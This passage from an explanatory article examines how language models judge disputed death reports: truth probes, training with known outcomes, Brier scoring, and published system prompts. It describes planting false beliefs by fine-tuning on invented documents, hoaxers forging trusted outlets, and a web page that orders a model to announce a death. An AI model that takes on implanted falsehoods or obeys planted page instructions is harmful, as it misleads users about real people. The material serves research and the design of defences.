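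Haller and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA's answers and found that the probes scored at least 0.75 in Llama 3.1 8B, before any rewording. The activations therefore contain some information that separates the right answers from the popular wrong ones. But a probe trained on misconceptions could succeed by learning that popular answers are usually false in this test, whereas popular answers in ordinary text are usually true.

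A better design trains on statements where truth and popularity agree and tests on statements where they differ. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this with examples in the model's context instead of a probe. The examples were obvious truths and falsehoods, labelled as such. The models were then asked about surprising truths, such as the one about Mercury, and common misconceptions, which a model would get wrong if it had learned to label what sounds true.

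Performance on the same test did not improve steadily across versions of the OLMo 3 models saved during training. The models switched back and forth between judging what is true and judging what sounds true. In a related test with number patterns, the largest model's accuracy fell from 81% to 0% and returned to 81.7% within 40 billion tokens of training text, a small fraction of the total. Models may be able to make both judgements, and recent training text may affect which one they apply.

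*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) used claims that were once widely believed, such as the idea, accepted in Charles Darwin's time, that light waves travel through a substance called the luminiferous aether. The researchers scaled the probe scores so that ordinary false statements averaged 0 and ordinary true ones averaged 1. After they trained Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures, claims that these figures would have believed scored 0.43, only 0.05 more than before.

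Playing the part thus changed the model's writing much more than the probe's scores. But judging from the figures, the old beliefs scored about 0.38 even before the training, well above ordinary falsehoods. This gap would be expected if the probe partly detects what people have said, though it may instead exist because the ordinary falsehoods were more obvious. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) similarly suggests that probes capture an overlap between widely accepted beliefs and facts.

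### Facts that researchers have implanted

*Believe It or Not* implants false facts in a model to separate what the model treats as true from what is true. For each fact, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. One set claimed that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model trained on it used 450°F when it wrote code for an oven. Models trained this way also generally defended the false facts in debates with another model.

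The researchers then applied a probe trained on ordinary true and false statements. For most of the implanted facts, it labelled the false version true and the original fact false. The main exceptions were blatant falsehoods, such as a changed law of gravity. The probe therefore tracked what the model had come to treat as true.

In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained probes specifically to tell them apart. They always tested the probes on a subject left out of the training. The probes caught most of the false claims. They missed three of the five about recent events within the period covered by the model's original training text, and all of those about later events, such as the claim that in January 2025 Indonesia had withdrawn its application to join the BRICS group of countries.

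The invented documents used to implant facts contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does. A probe that detects an implanted fact may have picked up traces of that style, so detection doesn't show that the model disbelieves the fact.

False facts supplied in the context are less persistent than those learned in training. In *Believe It or Not*, telling the model a falsehood also changed the ordinary probe's reading, but the model often abandoned the claim when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a model to accept facts supplied in its context. This worked better than prompting alone, but the model still gave up the false facts under repeated challenge more readily than models trained directly on the invented documents.

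### A death after training ended

The claims about later events are the closest parallel to a death hoax that enters a model's next round of training. Nothing in the older text contradicts a report that Korvane died last month, just as nothing contradicted the claim about Indonesia. If the model learned the hoax, a probe would probably classify the report as true. But few hoaxes about a retired minister would produce 40,000 documents, so the experiment doesn't show how easily a model would learn one.

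Without such documents, a model has nothing from which to learn of a later death, whether real or invented. The argument has four premises.

1. A probe's answer depends only on the model's activations and the probe's own weights.
2. The activations depend only on the model's parameters and the text in its context.
3. Neither the parameters nor the probe's weights change after training ends.
4. A person can die after that date without any change to the text in the context.

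Without search results, a model trained before Dharmendra's death had the same activations for "Dharmendra is alive" on 23 November, when the sentence was true, as on 25 November, when it was false. The probe therefore gives the same answer whether or not the person has died, so it must be wrong in one of the two cases.

A probe can have this problem and still be highly accurate. Suppose that 1,000 politicians each have the same 3% chance as Korvane of having died since a model's training text ended. A probe that labels them all alive is right about 97% of the time but identifies none of the 30 or so who have died. If the model has equally good evidence about each of them, a probe can distinguish the dead from the living only by luck.

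Adding the Courier's and the Post's articles to the context gives the model more evidence, and a probe may show which article the model has accepted. This is useful if the model's answer differs from its internal conclusion, for instance because the user insists that Korvane is dead. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) found that such signals help predict whether a model will take back a wrong answer. It suggests that probes detect what the model believes more directly than they detect what is true. But a more accurate probe won't correct the model's conclusion if both articles are wrong.

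A probe can also make a model look more certain than it is. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises probes that place every statement on a scale from false to true, even when the model has too little information to support either answer. Such a probe would still assign a probability to a statement about a schoolteacher who appears nowhere in the training text.

### Can broad knowledge expose a false report?

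One might object that a model can judge a report of a death without having read about that death before. It can use information about how diseases spread, people's ages, which hospitals exist and how families usually announce a death, and this should have been enough to reject the story of Trump's death from rabies.

This is correct and fits the premises, because general knowledge is part of the evidence a model has received. It can even be stronger evidence than a source's reputation. In the earlier example, a hoax site's report raised the probability of Korvane's death to 8.3%. Suppose a model checks the report for implausible details, and that 95% of the site's true reports but only 10% of its false ones would pass. If the report passes, the odds of death are multiplied by 9.5 and the probability rises to 46%.

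The check is almost useless if the hoaxer is careful. If 90% of the site's false reports would also pass it, the probability rises only to 8.7%. Probes showed the same pattern with implanted facts, detecting the blatant falsehoods but missing the plausible ones about recent events.

Honest mistakes are even harder to detect from their content. For example, Dharmendra's age and illness made the false report of his death about as plausible as the true one.

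## Training and instructions that improve the judgement

An honest mistake like the one about Dharmendra is hard to tell from an accurate report until the truth is known. A developer fine-tuning a model to handle such reports better could base the reward on people's ratings, on agreement among sources or models, or on the outcome once it is known. These rewards teach the same thing when everybody is right, but if everybody makes the same mistake, the first two can reinforce it.

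### What to reward

Suppose a developer collects 100 cases like the one on 11 November 2025, in which several large newsrooms report that an elderly patient has died and nobody has yet denied it. The patient is dead in 85 of them and alive in the other 15.

If people rate the model's answers that same morning, they will check the same news sites the model read and mark "dead" as correct in all 100 cases. A model that maximises their ratings learns to say "dead" with complete confidence. It has learned what a person believes after reading the news. Hiring more raters won't help if they all consult the same outlets.

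Instead of using raters, the developer can reward whichever answer most sources give, or ask several models and reward the most common answer. This works when different sources or models make different errors, but in these 100 cases the sources all report a death, so the model again learns to say "dead" every time. Models are also likely to share errors if they trained on much the same web text and read the same search results. Rewarding them for agreeing makes them agree more, which a developer could mistake for progress.

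If the developer waits for the outcomes, the model is penalised for saying that the 15 living patients are dead. A model that can't tell the living from the dead then scores best by giving each patient an 85% chance of being dead, provided the scoring rule rewards accurate probabilities. If most of the false reports rely on an unnamed member of the patient's team, the model can also learn to be less sure of reports with such a source. Known outcomes let the model learn from the newsrooms' shared mistake, just as they exposed the copiers in the truth discovery example.

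Recorded outcomes can be wrong too. If the developer looks them up in an encyclopedia that has repeated a hoax, the model will learn to believe that hoax and perhaps others like it. But a funeral or a live appearance corrects most errors about deaths within days, whereas the ratings of someone who finished work on 11 November stay uncorrected.

### A training set of death reports

None of the studies described so far trained a model on the outcomes of real death reports. A developer could build a training set for this in four steps:

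1. Choose a person and an hour, such as Dharmendra at noon on 11 November 2025.
2. Collect the articles that a reader could have found at that hour, with their publishers and times, and hide everything that anyone published or edited later.
3. Ask the model for the probability that the person had died by that hour.
4. Score the probability against the fact as established later.

The right answer depends on when the question is asked. For Dharmendra it is "alive" on 11 November and "dead" on the evening of 24 November, although the first articles on the two days looked alike. One event can supply several cases, for example one after the first report, one after the family's denial and one after the newsrooms delete their stories. The developer should keep all the cases from one event together, either in the training set or in the test set, because a model that has trained on one can recognise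 the others. Some cases must also have the reliable source in the minority, like the eyewitness in the Giffords case, so that a model can't do well just by choosing the answer most sources give.

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, took similar care over timing. From 9 to 22 February 2026, they asked six commercial chatbots 2,100 questions drawn from reports published the same day by six BBC regional services. The best systems answered over 90% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. But the answers came from those reports, so the test measures how well a chatbot finds and repeats current news. If the BBC had wrongly reported a death during that period, a chatbot would have been marked correct for repeating the error. A training set meant to teach a model to judge credibility has to take its answers from something other than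 the articles.

### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is a common way to score probabilities, and meteorologists have long used it for weather forecasts. If the model gives death a probability p, its score is (p − y)², where y is 1 if the person is dead and 0 if the person is alive. Lower scores are better. If the true chance of death, given what the articles contain, is q, the average score is

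q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The model can't change the first term on the right. The second term is zero only when p equals q, so the model does best by stating the true chance.

In the earlier example, a wire service reports Edda Korvane's death, her family denies it, and the probability that she is dead is 0.85.

| Stated probability of death | Score if she is dead | Score if she is alive | Average score |
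|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.85 | 0.0225 | 0.7225 | 0.1275 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.15 |

A model that gives death a probability of 0.85 receives an average penalty of 0.1275, while one that gives it a probability of 1 receives 0.15. A developer who rewarded only the correct choice between "dead" and "alive" would reward both answers equally, since both favour death and are right 85% of the time.

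A model also scores better if it can tell good reports from bad ones. Suppose the articles name a doctor for 60 of the 100 patients, and 57 of those patients are dead. For the other 40 the articles name nobody, and 28 are dead. A model that assigns a 95% probability of death to each patient in the first group and 70% to each in the second has an average score of 0.1125, compared with 0.1275 for a model that assigns 85% to everyone. Both models are perfectly calibrated, but the first scores better because it distinguishes between the two kinds of report.

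The Brier score penalises overconfidence fairly lightly. In the Korvane example, giving a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.85 raises the average score only from 0.128 to 0.147. The logarithmic penalty used to train models on text would rise from 0.42 to 0.70, and it would be infinite for a model that gave a living person a probability of 1 of being dead. A developer most worried about declaring living people dead might therefore prefer the logarithmic penalty, but a single mislabelled case can then have a huge effect on training.

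### Problems with the data

Later text can easily leak into the articles. The outlets that wrongly announced Dharmendra's death turned some of their stories into "health updates", so a page downloaded a week later may keep its original date but contain the correction. A sidebar that links to newer stories can also reveal the outcome. Developers need copies saved at the time. They also need events from after the model's original training, because a model that has already learned the outcome can answer without using the articles. The choice of cases can give away the answer too. If every hoax in the set came from a fact-checking site and every real death from an obituary page, the hoaxes might mostly concern actors and the real deaths mostly politicians, and the model could learn to guess from the person's profession.

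Deaths are also so rare that a model could get a nearly perfect average score by giving everyone the same tiny probability every day. Developers can avoid this by including only days when somebody reported a death, but the share of true reports in the training set then becomes the model's starting assumption. If half of those reports are true, but 90% of the reports users ask about are true, the model's odds will be nine times too low, and it will give a probability of 50% when it should give 90%. Errors by careful outlets are rarer still. An outlet that is wrong in 1 of every 200 death reports has a 37% chance of making no mistakes in its next 200, so a model will probably learn more about kinds of outlets than about any particular one.

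Some labels are open to dispute. If a developer used the official time of Islam Karimov's death, the Uzbek government's claim on 29 August 2016 that he was "stable" would count as evidence that official denials are reliable, and Fergana's report would count as an error. The developer could leave out the days between his stroke and the announcement, but doing so in every such case would remove many examples from which a model could learn that governments hide deaths. It might be better to keep them and ask a different question, such as whether the president ever appeared in public again.

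The hardest problem is that hoaxers can imitate the outlets that a model has learned to trust. Suppose genuine death reports from the *Meridale Courier* are right 99.5% of the time, and 1 in 100 training articles under its name is a forgery that reports a false death. The model learns that such articles are right about 98.5% of the time. If hoaxers later produce half of all the articles under that name, fewer than 50% will be true, but the model's estimate will stay at 98.5% until someone retrains it. Adding forgeries to the training set helps only against forgeries of the same kind. A better safeguard is for the search system to give the model each page's web address, because a forger can't publish on the *Courier*'s website without breaking into it.

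### Models that learned from outcomes

Researchers have used outcomes to train models in forecasting, where the questions concern events that have not happened yet. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) had two 14-billion-parameter models write pairs of forecasts on questions whose answers became known only after the models' training ended. They then fine-tuned each model to prefer the forecast in each pair that came closer to the outcome. On new questions, the models were 7% to 10% more accurate than before. The models also beat copies fine-tuned on random outcomes, so practice at writing forecasts doesn't explain the gain.

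Ranking pairs of forecasts by closeness to the outcome can favour overconfidence, a weakness the Brier score avoids. If the true chance of death is 0.85, a forecast of 1 is closer to the outcome than a forecast of 0.85 in 85% of cases, so it ranks higher in most pairs.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the Brier score itself. Their model gave an answer and its confidence q in that answer, and received the reward

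c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong. On questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, a model trained only to be correct had an average gap of 0.37 between its confidence and how often it was right. With the new reward the gap was 0.03, and accuracy hardly changed. This is encouraging for death reports, because it suggests that a model can learn to state its uncertainty without becoming much worse at answering.

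In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) generated forecasting questions automatically from daily news. They used a fixed offline collection of articles to keep later information out. Their 8-billion-parameter model matched much larger commercial models on questions about May to August 2025.

These results don't show that a model learns which sources to believe. Forecasters can do well by knowing how often events of a given kind happen, and they rarely encounter articles invented to fool them. A developer could test whether a model considers credibility by swapping the publishers' names on two conflicting articles and checking whether its probability shifts toward the claim now attributed to the more reliable publisher.

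Training on conflicting documents addresses the sources more directly, but has had other limits so far. Fine-tuning by Schuster and colleagues greatly reduced repetition bias but kept the original model's ranking of sources. Li, Chu and colleagues trained a model to be harder to mislead, but it also became less likely to accept the corrections it needed.

In an earlier approach, credibility-aware generation, each document in the context carries a label such as high, medium or low credibility. Pan and colleagues (2024), who introduced it in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, fine-tuned models to take these labels into account in their answers. This can keep bad documents from misleading the model if the labels are right, but somebody else has to assign them. India Today's mistaken report of 11 November 2025 would presumably have been labelled highly credible.

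### Anthropic's published instructions

Developers can also instruct a model through a system prompt, which is text they place in the context before the user's first message. Anthropic publishes some of the system prompts for its Claude models, so anyone can check what they contain about events the model can't have learned about in training.

The entry dated 9 November 2026 in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the end of May 2026 as the model's knowledge cutoff. It tells Claude to neither confirm nor deny claims about later events that it can't verify without a search, to warn that its information may be outdated, and to point the user to web search. Anthropic's *System Prompts* contains nearly the same rule for Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which came out between February and April 2026. None of these texts has a rule about deaths.

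The rule would have prevented the model from insisting that Dharmendra was alive after he had died. But it applies in the same way to a plausible report about an 89-year-old man in hospital and to the story that Trump died of rabies. Claude may add that the Trump story is very unlikely, but the rule doesn't require it.

Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) adds that Claude should say so when it states a fact it can't verify, and should admit ignorance instead of guessing when it has no real basis for an answer. It also calls for brief caveats, so that most of the response is about the main answer. When a death is disputed, the uncertainty is the main answer, and Claude has to recognise this for itself. The April 2026 prompt for Opus 4.7 also told Claude to search again if the first results weren't relevant. DuckDuckGo's assistant needed to do this when it found a report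 about a man in Ohio.

These published rules may not apply to most questions about a reported death. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version for its current models, used in some chats with web search off, but not the versions used with search on. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Claude has a rule to search before answering about a death. When Willison (2026) asked Fable 5.1 about the missing parts, its list included web search and citation guidelines (*Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*). A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, though this one fits Anthropic's statement. In *Claude Opus 4.7 — System Prompt Diff*, elvec1o posted an unofficial copy of an Opus 4.7 prompt that has a section about present-day facts called "search_first", but Anthropic has not confirmed that the copy is genuine.

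Companies that build on Claude can give it a search tool, and Anthropic's *Web search tool* explains that Claude then decides when to search. Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* describes a test of whether Claude would search when given more than 200 prompts about the US midterms, each in three variations. A similar test for deaths could include questions that don't mention death, such as "How old is Edda Korvane?" It would show whether the model looks for evidence but not whether it judges the evidence well.

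Anthropic sometimes puts the facts themselves in the prompt. It told Opus 5 that the company had suspended access to two models in June 2026, after Opus 5's cutoff, and it gave Opus 4.6 the result of the 2024 US presidential election. This works for a handful of important events, but a prompt can't list everyone who has died since a model's training ended.

Anthropic's constitution is a much longer document about the character and values that Anthropic wants Claude to have. Anthropic says it fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, towards those values, so the constitution affects training as well as the text in the context. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to hold beliefs with the confidence that the evidence supports, even when it disagrees with official scientific or government bodies, and to be sceptical of content from unreliable websites.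 Both principles suit the Karimov case, where the official denial was misleading. But the constitution doesn't rank news outlets or set how many reports establish a death, so Claude must work out which websites are unreliable.

Anthropic leaves some of the checking to users. In *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses*, it advises them not to treat Claude as their only source of truth and to review the sources it cites.

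### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The version of 27 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) lists ways to limit the harm from a model's errors, including avoiding factual mistakes, expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves. It also ranks responses from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

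This ranking doesn't settle how sure a model should be before it stops hedging. Suppose a confident right answer scores 1 point, a hedged right answer 0.8 and a hedged wrong answer −0.5. If the model has an 85% chance of being right, hedging scores 0.605 points on average. A confident answer averages 0.70, which is better than hedging, if a confident mistake loses 1 point, but only 0.55 if it loses 2. Both penalties fit the Spec's order. For a false report of someone's death, the larger penalty seems more appropriate.

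In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi lists the authority level of each rule in the February 2025 version. Expressing uncertainty was a guideline, the weakest kind of rule, while avoiding factual errors ranked one level higher. A user who asked for a one-word answer might therefore get "dead" with no mention of uncertainty.

The Spec's best-known ranking, the chain of command, deals with instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents it as a way to decide which instructions apply when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. The commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* notes that untrusted data comes last and that models ignore it by default. This protects against a web page that orders the model to announce Korvane's death. But if the page only reports that she has died, its lack of authority to give orders doesn't help the model judge how likely the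 report is to be true.

### An answer about Edda Korvane

Suppose a user asks on the evening of Wednesday 4 March whether Edda Korvane is dead, and the model has found only the two articles. A good answer might be:

> Edda Korvane is probably alive, but I can't confirm it. On Tuesday the *Meridale Courier* reported that she had died on Monday night at St Brannoc's Hospital, citing an unnamed member of her staff. Today the *Northgate Post* reported that her office says she is alive and recovering from an operation. I give more weight to the office because its statement is more recent and on the record, and I think there's about an 85% chance that she is alive. I haven't found a statement from the hospital or any sign of her in public since Monday. A live appearance or an official death notice would settle the question.

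The answer lists who reported what and when, and separates her office's claim from anything others have confirmed. It also gives a definite estimate, so the user doesn't have to guess what "conflicting reports" implies.

The 85% depends on assumptions that the model should be able to defend. Suppose a woman of 71 who has just had an operation has a 1 in 200 chance of dying that day, and the Courier's report is 500 times as likely if she is dead as if she is alive. The report then raises the odds that she is dead to about 2.5 to 1. If her office's denial is 16 times as likely when she is alive as when she is dead, it lowers those odds to about 0.16 to 1, or a 14% chance that she is dead. If the report came from a wire service instead, or the denial came from an office known for hiding illness, the model could reasonably conclude that she is more likely dead than alive.

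If the user had asked when Korvane died, the model should have begun by questioning the assumption that she did. If the user returns on Thursday, the model should search again before repeating its answer.

### Should developers keep a list of trusted outlets?

A developer could avoid much of this by letting the model rely only on approved outlets for news of a death. Supporters of such lists can point to the rabies hoax, since no sensible list would have included the WKNA site and its article would never have reached the model. A list also blocks a network of 340 hoax pages as easily as a single page, and hoaxers can't get around it by writing more convincingly. If the developer publishes the list, outsiders can inspect it. Models already favour some outlets over others, as Khan and colleagues found with AI agents, and users may never learn which.

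Opponents reply that a model restricted to a list of approved outlets will treat the errors of large institutions as facts. A sensible list would probably have included most of the large outlets that wrongly reported the deaths of Dharmendra and Giffords. Approved outlets also tend to use the same news agencies, so restricting a model to them can leave it with many reports but little independent evidence. A list made in 2016 might well have left out Fergana, an exile's website that reported Karimov's death four days before Uzbek state television confirmed it.

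People who draw up a list may also favour outlets that share their politics, their language or their idea of a serious newspaper. New outlets can't easily build a reputation if models never read them. A small local paper may be the only one to report the death of a retired schoolteacher, and a model restricted to national newspapers would keep describing her as alive.

Anthropic's published prompts name trusted sources on a few subjects. For the dose of a children's medicine, the Opus 5 prompt tells Claude to check the product's label against an official copy, such as the one on DailyMed, a US government database. The Fable 5.1 prompt names three websites about drug safety. Willison identified these as the first addresses outside Anthropic's own sites in any Claude prompt on record. Neither prompt names a news outlet. A medicine's label is the authority on its recommended dose, so an official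 copy can settle the question, but no newspaper is the authority on whether a person has died. A death register comes closer, though it may take days to record the death and the public often can't search it.

Even a short list needs maintenance. Both prompts instruct Claude to direct people to the National Alliance for Eating Disorders helpline instead of NEDA's, which has closed permanently. A list of news outlets would be much longer, and an outlet can decline or change owners without a sign as obvious as a helpline closing.

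Much of the disagreement is about lists of approved outlets that exclude all other sources. A developer can instead use a list to set a starting level of trust and let other evidence change it. An approved outlet's report would then count for a lot, but less if it cited only another approved outlet, and a report from an unknown site would be a reason to search further. This gives less protection, since a convincing hoax could still get through. The experiments with CONFACT suggest the loss may be small for ordinary disputed claims, because removing unreliable publishers made almost no difference there. They don't show whether this holds in the first hour after a reported death, when a hoax may be the only page a search can find.
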